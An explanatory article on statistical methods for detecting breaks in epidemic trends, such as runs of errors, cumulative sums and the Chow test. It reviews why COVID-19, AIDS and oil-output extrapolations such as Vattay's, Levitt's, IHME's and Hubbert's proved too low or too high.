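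Those infections are harder to divide between the remaining explanations, which overlap. The timing of the lockdown damages the forecast most, because it removes the reason to expect the early decline to continue. Regional delays could explain a factor of about two, since Lombardy had a little under half of the official deaths. Neither is a break on 17 March in the sense Vattay meant, and the figures can be explained without any change in the disease or its treatment on that date.

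Better data could distinguish between these explanations. If regional delays were responsible, the break should disappear when each province is plotted separately. *Variation in excess all-cause mortality by age, sex, and province* argues for using Italy's 107 provinces instead of its 20 regions, since mortality rose most along the border between Lombardy and Emilia-Romagna. If restrictions drove the decline, growth in deaths should slow about two weeks after each place introduced them. Istat's registry of daily deaths by municipality, which Ciminelli and Garcia-Mandico used, is detailed enough for both tests.

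Hospital saturation would show up as a rise in deaths per infection within the same age group and province as beds filled up, followed by a fall as they emptied. Measuring that requires one more kind of data, a count of infections that depends neither on deaths nor on who could get a test, such as weekly swabs from a random sample of the population. Nobody collected such data in March 2020. The later antibody survey shows roughly how many people had caught the virus by the summer, but not in which week they caught it.

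## Detecting a break and forecasting after it

When Italy's death toll passed 4,000 on 20 March, Vattay's first line gave a growth rate of 8.0%, but the reported two-day rate was 13.1%. The gap could have meant that the trend had changed, that the count included a batch of deaths reported late, or that the line had been wrong from the start.

### Runs of errors and cumulative sums

If the line is right, the next growth rate is about as likely to fall above it as below it. One point above the line shows very little, but the chance of five in a row above it is only 1 in 32. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, so the table uses single-day rates instead of overlapping two-day ones.

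| Date (March 2020) | First line | Single-day growth rate | Error (percentage points) | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12.2% | 16.0% | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 19 | 10.5% | 12.5% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 8.0% | 15.6% | 7.6 | 8.1 |
| 21 | 4.7% | 16.4% | 11.7 | 18.0 |
| 22 | 2.1% | 11.9% | 9.8 | 26.1 |
| 23 | −0.3% | 9.9% | 10.2 | 34.5 |
| 24 | −3.3% | 10.9% | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| 25 | −6.1% | 9.1% | 15.2 | 60.5 |

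Counting runs ignores the size of the errors. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds them up:

C today = the larger of 0 and (C yesterday + today's error − k)

The allowance k stops small random errors from building up, and is usually half the standard deviation of the errors. The alarm threshold is usually four or five standard deviations. The single-day rates from 11 to 17 March scatter around a fitted line with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so k is 1.75 points and a threshold of four standard deviations is 14 points. The chart passes that threshold on 21 March.

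Any rule will eventually give a false alarm if a forecaster checks it every day. The next table shows the average time to the first false alarm if the line is exactly right and the errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Rule | Alarm in Italy | Average wait for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Three days in a row above the line | 20 March | 14 days |
| One error above 7 points (two standard deviations) | 20 March | 44 days |
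| One error above 10.5 points (three standard deviations) | 21 March | 2 years |
| Cumulative sum above 14 | 21 March | 11 months |
| Five days in a row above the line | 22 March | 62 days |
| Eight days in a row above the line | 25 March | 17 months |

The quickest rules also raise the most false alarms. The cumulative sum did no better here than waiting for one very large error, because the Italian errors grew so fast. It is much better at catching small, persistent errors. If growth had stayed 3.5 points above the line, the cumulative sum would have taken about eight days on average to signal a break, while the three-standard-deviation rule would have taken 44.

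Forecasts can stay wrong in one direction for a long time if nobody responds to the repeated errors. In *Forecasting upper respiratory tract infection burden using high-dimensional time series data*, the forecasts were too high for around 15 weeks in early 2020, at every horizon from one to eight weeks. The likely causes include restrictions and changes in how readily people sought care.

The alarm dates for Italy are uncertain, partly because seven data points give only a rough idea of the scatter. If the true standard deviation were 7 percentage points, the cumulative sum would not raise the alarm until 24 March. All the rules also treat the line as exact, although the standard error of Vattay's slope was more than a quarter of the slope. With this uncertainty included, a least-squares fit to the two-day rates gives a 95% prediction range of −7% to 17% for 21 March. The reported rate was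 14.7%, and the rates on the other seven days were also within their ranges. So the alarms were good evidence against a forecast of 6,000 deaths, but not good evidence that anything about the epidemic had changed.

### Testing a known date

To test for a change on a particular date, a forecaster can use the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow. It compares one line through all the points with two separate lines, one for each side of the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than noise would produce:

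F = [(S − S1 − S2) / 2] / [(S1 + S2) / (n − 4)]

S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S1 and S2 are the sums around the separate lines, and n is the number of points. For the 15 two-day rates from 11 to 25 March, divided after 17 March,

F = [(40.8 − 17.7 − 8.9) / 2] / [(17.7 + 8.9) / 11] = 2.9

For a 5% false-alarm rate, F must exceed 4.0 to signal a break. With single-day rates, F is only 0.9. A forecaster who repeated the test every evening would have come closest to an alarm on 22 March, when F was 4.2 and the threshold, which depends on the number of points, was 4.5. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the test would have raised an alarm on 21 March.

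The evidence for a break on 17 March is therefore weak, and even these figures overstate it. The Chow test assumes that the date was chosen without looking at the data, but Vattay picked it after seeing the plot.

### Searching for an unknown date

A forecaster with no break date in mind can calculate F for every possible date and use the largest value. Testing many dates makes a large F more likely to occur by chance, so the 5% threshold rises from 4.0 to about 5.9 in a large sample, and further in a small one.

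For Italy, F is largest when the data are divided after 14 March. It is 11.7 with two-day rates but only 4.3 with single-day rates. The 11.7 is probably inflated, because overlapping averages make errors persist from one day to the next, which can look like a break. If the break was real, it came three days before Vattay's last data point, at the end of the steep fall that gave the line its slope.

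Jiang, Zhao and Shao (2020), in *Time series analysis of COVID-19 infection curve*, also place a break on 14 March. They plot the logarithm of cumulative deaths against time, so that a straight segment means a constant growth rate, and search for the dates where the slope changes:

1. Draw 300 random stretches of the series.
2. In each stretch, try every possible break date and compare the lines fitted before and after it.
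3. Take the narrowest stretch in which the difference passes a threshold, and put a break where the difference is largest.
4. Divide the series there and repeat on both sides until nothing passes.

The threshold is set so that 95% of 1,000 simulated series of pure noise stay below it. Errors in real epidemic data persist from day to day, and this persistence is hard to estimate from a short series. Jiang and colleagues avoid having to estimate it by dividing the difference between the two lines by a measure of how much the fitted lines vary within each side.

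They found six breaks in Italian deaths between 29 February and 27 May. The first two were on 14 and 22 March, on either side of Vattay's date. The growth rate λ was about 26% a day before the first break and 15% between the two.

A break found this way doesn't have to correspond to an event. A smoothly slowing epidemic is a curve on a logarithmic plot, and the method has to divide that curve into straight segments. Jiang and colleagues regard breaks that fall close to interventions as partial evidence that the interventions worked, but Italy's national lockdown can't have caused the first break they found in Italian confirmed cases. They date that break to 9 March, one day before the lockdown took effect, and Pellis and colleagues found that measures took at least nine days to show in confirmed cases.

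In simulations, Jiang and colleagues halved the growth rate in the middle of a 100-day series. When the errors were independent, the test detected the change 91% of the time. When neighbouring errors had a correlation of 0.5, it detected only 27% of the changes, and false alarms rose from 2.6% to 9.3%. With 500 days of data, it detected every change. The method can't place a break in the latest tenth of a series, so a forecaster with 100 days of data would have to wait at least ten days to detect one.

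Different methods can find different numbers of breaks in the same data. *Improved identification of breakpoints in piecewise regression and its applications* (2024) compares several methods on South Korean cases from January 2020 to July 2021. One finds 24 breaks and another finds 12, and the two fit the data about equally well.

### Forecasting from the last segment

Jiang and colleagues discard all data from before the last break, fit a curve to the rest and extend that curve. They tested this method on American deaths from five starting dates between 27 April and 25 May 2020. The table gives the average error in the cumulative total, ignoring its direction.

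| Forecast | About one week ahead | About two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve, last segment | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Quadratic, last segment | 2.7% | 7.3% |
| Straight line, last segment | 4.7% | 17.5% |
| Logistic curve, whole series | 20.6% | 27.8% |

Discarding the old data made the logistic forecast far more accurate. At one week ahead, it was about as good as the best of the five epidemiological models in the comparison, and at two weeks it was better than all but one of them.

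As with Hubei, errors in the cumulative total look much smaller than errors in the deaths still to come. The 27 April forecast of the total for 9 May was 6% too low, but it underestimated deaths in the final week by 26%. The test was also fairly easy because American deaths fell every week, from 12,400 in the week to 9 May to 5,900 in the week to 6 June, with no new surge to forecast.

### What to do with the old data

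After a break, a forecaster can refit the line to the new points alone. This removes the old trend's influence but makes the estimate very unstable. On 20 March, a line through Italy's two-day rates from 18 March onwards would have forecast a final total of 24,600 deaths, whereas the first wave killed 34,744 people. On 21 and 22 March the line would have sloped upwards and given no final total. The forecast would then have been 23,500 on 23 March, 18,100 on 24 March and 17,100 on 25 March.

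Discounting old data is a compromise. If each point's weight halves every three days, the fit always has enough points, and the older ones gradually lose their influence. The choice of how to treat old data would have mattered a great deal on the evening of 21 March.

| Growth rates used | Forecast final total |
|---|---|
| All since 11 March, weighted equally | 12,800 |
| All since 11 March, weight halving every three days | 21,400 |
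| Since 18 March only | None |

The three-day half-life is as arbitrary as a starting day. A longer one makes the forecast steadier but slower to notice the next change.

A third option is to forecast only the next few days instead of the final total, with a method that adjusts quickly after an error. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2021), in *The value of robust statistical forecasts in the Covid-19 pandemic*, argue that unexpected shifts make some large errors unavoidable. Errors become systematic when a model keeps returning to a level or trend that no longer applies, as Vattay's first line kept returning to 6,000.

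The simplest robust forecast starts from the latest count and assumes the latest growth rate will continue. On 18 March this would have given 8,400 deaths for 25 March, 12% more than the 7,503 reported. The first line, restarted from the same count, would have given 5,000, 33% too low.

Castle and colleagues use a more cautious method called Cardt. It averages three simple forecasts that limit projected growth in different ways, then smooths the result. When it used Italian deaths up to 5 March, the count was well outside its 80% range within two days. With one more day of data, its new forecast was close to the path deaths took.

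Cardt can also help detect a break. Castle and colleagues compare the latest forecast with an average of forecasts starting from each of the last four days. The average lags after a sudden change, so a wide gap between the two is a warning of a break.

For cumulative British deaths a week ahead, Cardt had an average error of 1.0%, against 1.1% for a model from Los Alamos National Laboratory. In a smaller comparison, Cardt's error was 4.1% and that of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation was 6.8%. Because Cardt relies on recent growth, Castle and colleagues expected its forecasts to be too high around the time an epidemic slows down. The simple rule has the same fault. On 23 March it would have forecast 13,000 Italian deaths for 30 March, when the count was 11,591.

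### Warnings from hospitals

Death counts lag, but Italy had more timely data. From 24 February, the civil protection department published daily figures for every region on hospital patients, intensive-care patients and tests, as *Application of CCTV Methodology to Analyze COVID-19 Evolution in Italy* describes.

Forecasters could have predicted Lombardy's shortage of intensive-care beds from its patient count and the growth in infections. The region had 19 COVID-19 patients in intensive care on 24 February, according to *Covid-19*, a study of intensive-care demand, and its confirmed infections grew by 23% a day up to 15 March. If intensive-care patients had increased at the same rate, they would have filled the region's 720 regular beds by about 13 March. Trentini and colleagues found that patients outnumbered those beds from 14 March.

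Hospital numbers can also show that a death forecast is implausible. Megna (2020), in *First month of the epidemic caused by COVID-19 in Italy*, counts 31,776 people in hospital on 30 March. Vattay's second line, fitted to data up to that day, predicted about 8,000 more deaths, for a total of 19,557. In Lombardy, 27% of the patients who entered hospital between 14 March and 25 April died. At that rate, about 8,600 of the 31,776 would die, without counting anyone who fell ill later or died outside hospital. The 27% became known only afterwards, and the risk for someone already in hospital may differ from the risk on admission. But even a rough version of this calculation would have cast doubt on the forecast.

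Some systems combine several indicators. *A Low-Cost Early Warning Method for Infectious Diseases with Asymptomatic Carriers* uses the share of positive tests together with hospital and intensive-care admissions. A national average would have hidden the regional differences in its alarm date, which is 1 March for Lombardy, 12 March for Liguria and 20 March for Valle d'Aosta.

Confirmed cases can also give some warning of a break in deaths. *Analysis of the evolution of the Sars-Cov-2 in Italy* found that deaths followed the case curve about four days later, at roughly 14% of its height. But a change in testing can make a break appear in the case counts when there is none, or hide a real one.

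### Saying when a forecast lapses

Most forecasts come with conditions, but these are often too vague to use. Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020), in *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19*, assume that the data are reliable and that the disease will keep following its past pattern. *Feasibility of very short-term forecast models for COVID-19 hospital-based surveillance* warns that models can simulate the future only if present conditions don't change, and that these can change substantially within two weeks. Both papers' conditions are sensible, but neither specifies when to stop using the forecast.

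A more useful condition names something that anyone can check. Vattay could have written that the forecast of 6,000 would lapse if:

- the growth rate stayed above the line for five days in a row;
- COVID-19 patients outnumbered the intensive-care beds open in any region;
- the government changed the restrictions.

The first condition would have ended the forecast on 22 March, the day the government also issued a new decree on restrictions. The second condition has to refer to open beds, because patients in Lombardy already outnumbered the regular beds before Vattay published. A forecast that ends too easily isn't useful either, so the forecaster should test the conditions on past outbreaks and count how often they would have ended a good forecast.

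### Combining forecasts from many teams

Unlike Vattay's forecast, *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020), from the US public health agency CDC, combined national forecasts from 35 modelling groups and looked only four weeks ahead. In September 2020, it predicted 3,300 to 7,500 new COVID-19 deaths in the week ending 26 September and a cumulative total of 200,000 to 211,000 by that date. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar multi-team effort in early 2021.

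Combining forecasts helps when teams make different mistakes, because some of the errors cancel out, but it doesn't remove mistakes the teams share. In the CDC's list of what each group assumed about social distancing, ten groups made assumptions about how it would change, and nearly three times as many assumed that existing measures would continue for all four weeks of the forecast. If people suddenly changed their behaviour, most of the forecasts would be wrong in the same direction.

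Turning points caused this kind of error in spring 2020. In *Short-term forecasting of the Coronavirus Pandemic*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2020) compared their robust forecasts with Imperial College London's weekly forecasts, which averaged three or four epidemiological models. In the week to 11 April, Imperial's forecasts of new deaths were 87% too high on average across 23 countries and regions. Its forecast for the United Kingdom was 13,900 deaths, and 5,562 people died. The robust forecasts were 2% too high on average, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Their average absolute error was 31%, compared with 91% for Imperial's. Two weeks later, when deaths were falling in most of the countries, the average absolute errors were closer, at 27% and 33%.

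Both groups were also too confident. Over the whole comparison, Imperial's 95% ranges contained the actual count 65% of the time, and the 80% ranges from Castle and colleagues contained it 60% of the time.

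## How other trend forecasts fared

Long before COVID-19, forecasters were estimating final totals by extending slowing trends. They did this for American oil for decades and for AIDS cases in 1990. In 2020, Levitt and a large research institute did the same for COVID-19 in dozens of countries. Most of the forecasts below were too low, as Vattay's was, but the growth they missed had different causes.

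### Farr's law and AIDS

In 1840 William Farr, a statistician in the office that registered deaths in England and Wales, fitted a smooth curve to the deaths in a recent smallpox epidemic. Later epidemiologists gave the name Farr's law to the idea that epidemics rise and fall along a roughly symmetrical bell curve.

Bell curves are easy to extrapolate because their growth slows in a regular way. In the series 100, 200, 320, 410, 419, 344, 225, the count first doubles, then grows 1.6-fold, then 1.28-fold, and each ratio is 80% of the one before. Three counts are enough to calculate all the rest, including the peak.

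In February 1866, while cattle plague was spreading through Britain, Farr used his law to predict that it would soon die away. It died away even faster than he had calculated, but Parliament ordered the slaughter of infected cattle that same month, so its decline is weak evidence for Farr's law.

In 1990 the American epidemiologists Bregman and Langmuir applied Farr's law to AIDS. They found that a bell curve closely fitted the six annual counts of cases reported in the United States from 1982 to 1987. The curve peaked in late 1988, fell to a low point by the mid-1990s and gave a total of about 200,000 cases. They expected cases to continue at a low level after that.

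| End of year | AIDS cases reported in the US so far |
|---|---|
| 1989 | 118,000 |
| 1991 | 206,000 |
| 1992 | 253,000 |
| 1995 | 513,000 |

The last figure overstates the error. In January 1993 officials widened the definition of AIDS, mainly to include people with HIV whose immune-cell counts had fallen very low, even if they had no AIDS-related illness. Reported cases roughly doubled that year to more than 100,000, of which only about 48,000 met the older criteria. If cases meeting those criteria had continued at 48,000 a year, the total at the end of 1995 would have been about 400,000. That is still twice the forecast, and the count had passed 200,000 before the definition changed.

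Bregman and Langmuir were right that growth was slowing. CDC's *HIV Prevalence Estimates and AIDS Case Projections for the United States* describes an analysis in which a straight line adequately fitted monthly cases from July 1987 to June 1989, adjusted for reporting delays. Cases were still rising but had stopped accelerating. On a bell curve, the rise is steady only briefly before it slows toward a peak, but a straight-line trend can keep rising.

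Part of the slowdown probably came from treatment. About half of infected people took more than ten years to develop AIDS, and from 1987 new drugs lengthened that time for some of them. Delaying AIDS slows the growth in cases even if just as many people are catching HIV. Brookmeyer, one of the analysts whose work CDC used, could reproduce the recent counts by assuming that treatment cut the risk of progression by 65% and reached half of the people in the later stage of infection and a tenth of those in the earlier stage.

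CDC's analysts mostly used back-calculation rather than extrapolating the case curve. This method uses the known incubation period to estimate how many past infections would produce the observed cases, then predicts future cases from those infections. CDC also published a range from the smallest to the largest prediction of several methods, some of which allowed for treatment and for up to 150,000 new infections a year.

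### Levitt on Brazil and the United States

By June 2020 Levitt had switched from the straight line that failed in Hubei to a Gompertz curve. He and two colleagues fitted the curve to several hundred outbreaks, using many different starting days for each, and took the most common final total as the forecast. They trusted a forecast once it had held steady for at least a week.

Brazil passed that test. When it had counted 47,000 deaths, the method forecast a stable final total of 98,000. Brazil reached that number in early August, when about 1,000 people a day were still dying. It had counted 195,000 deaths by the end of the year and eventually counted more than 700,000. The method also forecast a clear limit of 478,000 confirmed cases for Peru, which had more than a million by the end of December.

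Castorina and colleagues had advised forecasters to take a predicted total seriously only once it stopped changing. Brazil shows that a stable prediction isn't enough. Its daily deaths stayed near 1,000 from June to late August, and a plateau that long can produce the same predicted total every day without indicating when deaths will fall.

The method settled early on the right total in some places. Testing it retrospectively on truncated data, Levitt's group found that from 1 April it would have predicted Germany's total confirmed cases, and from 10 April the total deaths in Germany and New York City. Sweden is a better test because the group made that forecast in advance. In June it expected about 6,000 Swedish deaths, and the count was just under 5,900 at the end of September. All of these totals applied only to the first wave, and Sweden had passed 8,000 deaths by the end of the year.

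In his best-known forecast, Levitt wrote on 25 July 2020 that the US epidemic would be "done" in four weeks with fewer than 170,000 reported deaths. He had defined the end in advance as a week with a normal number of deaths from all causes, and had acknowledged that some reported COVID-19 deaths would continue. UnHerd (2020) published the forecast alongside an interview with him after the date had passed.

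Neither half of the forecast came true. The death count passed 170,000 in mid-August and was about 178,000 on August 25. By Levitt's own figures, deaths from all causes were about 5,000 a week above a normal 55,000. He conceded that the forecast had fared "less well than I hoped" and said he should have given a range, but he defended it as a milestone that had drawn attention to excess deaths.

Levitt's figure of 170,000 deaths was only 5% too low on the date he forecast. Giving a range would have helped with that error, but it would have helped less with his claim that the epidemic was ending. In the same interview, he said he did not expect a substantial winter wave, but in January 2021 more than 3,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19.

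Levitt's defence of an earlier forecast, that Israel would have no more than ten deaths, is weaker because it depends on choosing the measure and the baseline afterwards, which can make almost any forecast look right. He told UnHerd that he should have said excess deaths, since Israel had a few hundred fewer deaths in 2020 than in the same part of 2019. He then added that 2020 had about 1,000 more deaths than 2017 or 2018.

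### The IHME model

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, first built its model to help the university's hospitals plan for beds. By the end of March 2020 officials were citing it at White House press conferences.

*Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (IHME forecasting team, 2020) describes how the IHME model worked in April. The model assumed that cumulative deaths per person follow the running total under a bell curve, so daily deaths rise and fall symmetrically, as in Farr's law. Most American states had too few deaths to estimate the curve's height, steepness and peak date, so the model also used data from places that had already peaked. In March, the only completed wave available was Wuhan's. By mid-April, 13 places had passed their peak, six of them Italian regions.

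The peak date depended on how soon a place had introduced social distancing. The model assumed that places without full restrictions would adopt them within three weeks and that everyone would keep them until deaths were very low.

IHME knew by then that some peaks lasted longer than a bell curve allows. For places with at least 18 days of data, it therefore added together 13 bell curves with peaks two days apart and fitted each one's weight to the data. The sum can have a flatter top than a single bell curve, but it still falls to zero because all 13 curves do.

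| Forecast made in 2020 | US deaths forecast | 95% range | Forecast runs to | Deaths reported by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | 81,000 | 38,000–162,000 | Late July | 146,000 |
| Mid-April | 60,000 | 34,000–140,000 | End of July | 153,000 |
| 4 May, new model | 135,000 | 95,000–243,000 | 4 August | 156,000 |

The range in IHME's March forecast was wide enough to include the outcome. Its April forecast, made with more data, was lower and had a narrower range, and the United States passed its central figure before the end of that month. In March, IHME had also expected deaths nationwide to fall below ten a day, its definition of the end of the wave, by the first week of June, but there were 731 deaths on 1 June.

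Italy is a better test of the curve, because its lockdown stayed in place until 4 May. *New coronavirus forecasts* (Bonatti 2020) reports that on 7 April IHME forecast that daily deaths would reach zero on 19 May if Italy did not relax restrictions too early. Italy reported 162 deaths on 19 May. Since deaths trail infections by weeks, most of those people had caught the virus under lockdown, so most of the error came from the curve rather than the easing of restrictions. *Revisiting COVID-19 Model Predictions from April* (Lohr 2020) shows that Italy's deaths fell much more slowly than they had risen, but that a symmetric curve still matched the data up to 10 April.

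On 4 May IHME raised its forecast for Italy from 27,777 deaths to 31,458, with a range of 29,605 to 34,969. Italy had already counted about 29,000 deaths, more than the old forecast. By 4 August the toll was 35,171, just above the new range.

### Deaths outside the intervals

A 95% interval should miss about 5% of outcomes. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) checked IHME's forecasts of the next day's deaths in each American state. From 30 March to 2 April, the actual death counts in between 51% and 76% of states fell outside IHME's 95% intervals.

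Reporting noise probably caused some of those misses. On Monday, 30 March, 47% of states reported deaths below the interval, and on Tuesday 51% reported deaths above it. Late weekend reports would produce this pattern. But forecasters know that counts are noisy, and an interval for reported deaths should include that noise.

IHME revised the model in early April, and for the rest of the month its next-day intervals contained the death count in 74 to 100% of states. The improvement came from making the intervals much wider, as the central forecasts were no more accurate than before. Another revision in early May narrowed the intervals, and they then contained the count in only 45% of states.

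Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *A Case Study in Model Failure*, found the same sequence in New York State for forecasts up to two weeks ahead. Actual deaths fell outside the forecast intervals 46% of the time in late March, 26% in April and 47% after the May revision. Of three other models, only the one from Los Alamos National Laboratory did much better. It came near 95% coverage, but it began forecasting on 16 April, too late for the decisions that mattered most.

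IHME's forecasts of the number of intensive-care beds New York would need were far too high in late March. By late April they were too low, implying that no COVID-19 patients would need intensive care by mid-May, when many still did. Chin and colleagues argue that overestimates also did harm, because New York discharged more than 4,500 COVID-19 patients to nursing homes, believing that hospitals would need the beds.

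### Why IHME replaced the curve

By May American states were lifting restrictions, and a bell curve, which has only one peak, could not predict a second rise. Johns Hopkins' *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths*, a review of the first version of IHME's model, had noted that the approach could not easily capture slow declines or resurgences. On 4 May IHME combined its statistical curve with a model of transmission, which let it predict a new rise if people mixed more, according to MyNorthwest's *New IHME model nearly doubles projected COVID-19 deaths for the US* (2020).

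The old forecast projected 72,433 deaths by August, but more than 68,000 people had already died, according to GeekWire's *COVID-19 death projection*. At the then-current rate of about 1,750 deaths a day, the country would pass the August figure within three days.

IHME's forecast for Arizona went wrong in ways that the change of model could fix. In mid-April IHME expected the state's daily deaths to peak around 1 May, but they were still rising in July. Lohr examines the forecast's assumptions separately. The model assumed distancing until the end of May, followed by thorough testing and contact tracing, but Arizona let restaurants reopen on 11 May, and tests were hard to get. Arizona may also have differed from the European and Asian places that supplied the curve. Lohr finds that the assumption of symmetry was not the problem, because Arizona had not yet reached a peak from which deaths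 could fall.

### Hubbert's line for American oil

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, became famous for predicting in 1956 that American oil output would peak between about 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970. Hubbert took other geologists' estimates of the recoverable oil, 150 or 200 billion barrels, and drew a curve of output over time so that the area under it equaled the estimated total.

Hubbert later used a plot that needs no estimate from geologists. It shows each year's output divided by cumulative output, against cumulative output. This is Vattay's plot with barrels in place of deaths. A straight line through the points reaches zero at the total the country will ever produce.

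The table uses rounded official figures for American crude oil.

| Year | Output (billion barrels) | Cumulative output (billion barrels) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.5 | 93 | 3.8% |
| 1990 | 2.7 | 155 | 1.7% |
| 2005 | 1.9 | 190 | 1.0% |
| 2008 | 1.8 | 195 | 0.9% |
| 2015 | 3.4 | 213 | 1.6% |
| 2019 | 4.5 | 228 | 2.0% |

A line through the points for 1970 and 2005 falls by 2.8 percentage points over 97 billion barrels and reaches zero at about 225 billion barrels, the predicted total. In 2005 this forecast looked much safer than any epidemic forecast, because the decline had lasted 35 years and 84% of the predicted total had already been extracted.

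Then companies learned to extract oil from shale that had not been worth drilling, by combining horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid. The growth rate stopped falling after 2008 and had doubled by 2019. If output had followed the old line from 2008, it would have been about 0.9 billion barrels in 2019, a fifth of the actual figure. Cumulative output passed 225 billion barrels that year, and production reached a record.

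Output from the older fields did keep declining, so it is partly fair to defend the line as a forecast of conventional oil alone, with shale as a different resource. But the plot counts barrels without separating the two resources. Its total is the amount people will extract if the methods and prices behind the existing trend continue. High oil prices in the 2000s, partly a result of scarcity, gave companies a reason to change those methods.

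### What the failures have in common

The next table compares only what was still to come at the time of each forecast, as in the Hubei test. The AIDS row uses the estimate above for the old definition.

| Forecast | Forecast still to come | What came | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AIDS cases, from 1990 | 82,000 | 280,000 | End of 1995 |
| Deaths in Brazil, from June 2020 | 51,000 | 148,000 | End of 2020 |
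| US deaths (IHME), from mid-April 2020 | 27,000 | 120,000 | End of July 2020 |
| US deaths (Levitt), from 25 July 2020 | Under 24,000 | 32,000 | 25 August 2020 |
| US oil, from 2006 (billion barrels) | 35 | 65 | End of 2025 |

Vattay's first Italian forecast would top this table. It predicted 3,500 deaths, and more than nine times as many followed. In every row, the forecaster measured a real slowdown and then used a curve to project it to a limit.

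Growth continued for different reasons in each case. With AIDS, the meaning of the count changed twice in opposite directions, as treatment delayed diagnoses and the new definition brought them forward. In the United States in 2020, people and governments changed their behaviour. Falling deaths were a reason to reopen, so the decline that a forecaster wanted to extend helped to end itself. The virus also reached places that the spring wave had largely missed, which resembles the arrival of shale oil more than a change in behaviour. In Italy the restrictions held, but IHME's forecast used a curve with the wrong shape.

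These causes need different remedies. A more flexible curve would have improved the Italian forecast but would not have predicted shale drilling or Arizona's reopening. Counting HIV infections directly would have avoided the AIDS error, but better counts would probably have changed little in Brazil.

### Ioannidis and colleagues on why forecasts fail

Famous failures are a biased sample. Many well-known forecasts were too high rather than too low, including most of the examples in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020). One simulation predicted more than 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month of its reopening, but 896 people died. Officials in New York planned for up to 140,000 hospital beds, but 18,569 COVID-19 patients were in hospital when intensive-care use first began to fall.

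Ioannidis and colleagues list about a dozen reasons why COVID-19 forecasts failed. Early data made the virus look deadlier than it was, and different sources gave different death counts for the same day. Many models assumed that everyone mixes equally with everyone else. Modellers kept their code private, copied each other, and looked only at COVID-19 while ignoring the harm that restrictions might do. Ioannidis and colleagues think that better data, open code and tests in real time could fix some of these problems. But they consider it impossible to stop small errors in an exponential model's inputs from becoming large errors in its output.

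Most of this is sensible, but the critics' scoring is uneven. In one of their examples, Ashish Jha of Harvard said in June 2020 that the United States would pass 200,000 deaths in September. The critics countered that daily deaths had since dropped to about 600, below the 800 to 1,000 that Jha had assumed, and left the September total to be filled in later. Deaths rose again in July, and the count passed 200,000 on 22 September. The critics had treated a short decline as evidence about the final outcome, which is the mistake behind most of the forecasts in this section.

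Gelman (2020), in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, points out that Ioannidis made a similar error when he estimated on 9 April that COVID-19 would kill fewer than 40,000 Americans that season. The country passed that number within two weeks. A later version of the paper acknowledges his failed forecasts. Gelman also objects to using IHME's model as evidence against epidemic modelling in general, because he doesn't consider it representative of more serious work.

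Larger evaluations support part of the complaint. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two thirds of the models predicted confirmed cases less accurately than the crude assumption that cases would stay the same, and a third did worse than extending a straight line. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* examined 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams and found that 95% intervals contained the actual number of cases less than half the time while major waves were growing. Combined forecasts did best in the second study but had no clear advantage in the first.

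### The reply from Taleb and colleagues

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that the forecasters and their critics were both wrong, because it never made sense to forecast a single number or to score one. Part of their argument is that underestimating the growth rate causes a larger error in the death toll than overestimating it by the same amount. If deaths grow at a continuous rate of 10% a day, they multiply by 20 in 30 days. At 8% they multiply by 11, and at 12% by 37.

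They also argue that pandemics have such extreme outcomes that their average death toll may not be finite. If so, more observations won't make an estimate of the average more stable. A government should plan for the extremes, as Dutch engineers do when they build sea walls, and act before the evidence is complete.

Ioannidis and colleagues reply that this claim is based on 72 famous epidemics, and that historians rarely recorded small ones. They add that precautions can also do harm, possibly extreme harm. In the later version of their paper, they accept that planning for extremes makes sense at the start of an outbreak, but say ordinary estimates should replace it as data accumulate. That seems right for a forecaster with a complete wave to study, but on 17 March 2020 a forecaster in Italy had about a week of usable growth rates.

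Taleb and colleagues' most important point for scoring is that forecasts change behaviour. If a warning leads people to stay at home and fewer die, the low toll doesn't show that the warning was wrong. This is a good defence of some of the high forecasts that Ioannidis and colleagues list, including the one for Georgia, which depended on how people behaved after reopening. Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023) make a related point about governments in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy*.

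People's response to a forecast is a poor defence of forecasts that were too low. A forecast that an epidemic is nearly over may encourage people to relax, and if deaths then rise, the forecast has helped to make itself wrong. Changes in behaviour also cannot excuse IHME's misses in late March, when deaths in up to three quarters of states fell outside its interval for the following day. Nothing people did overnight could have changed the number of deaths the next day.
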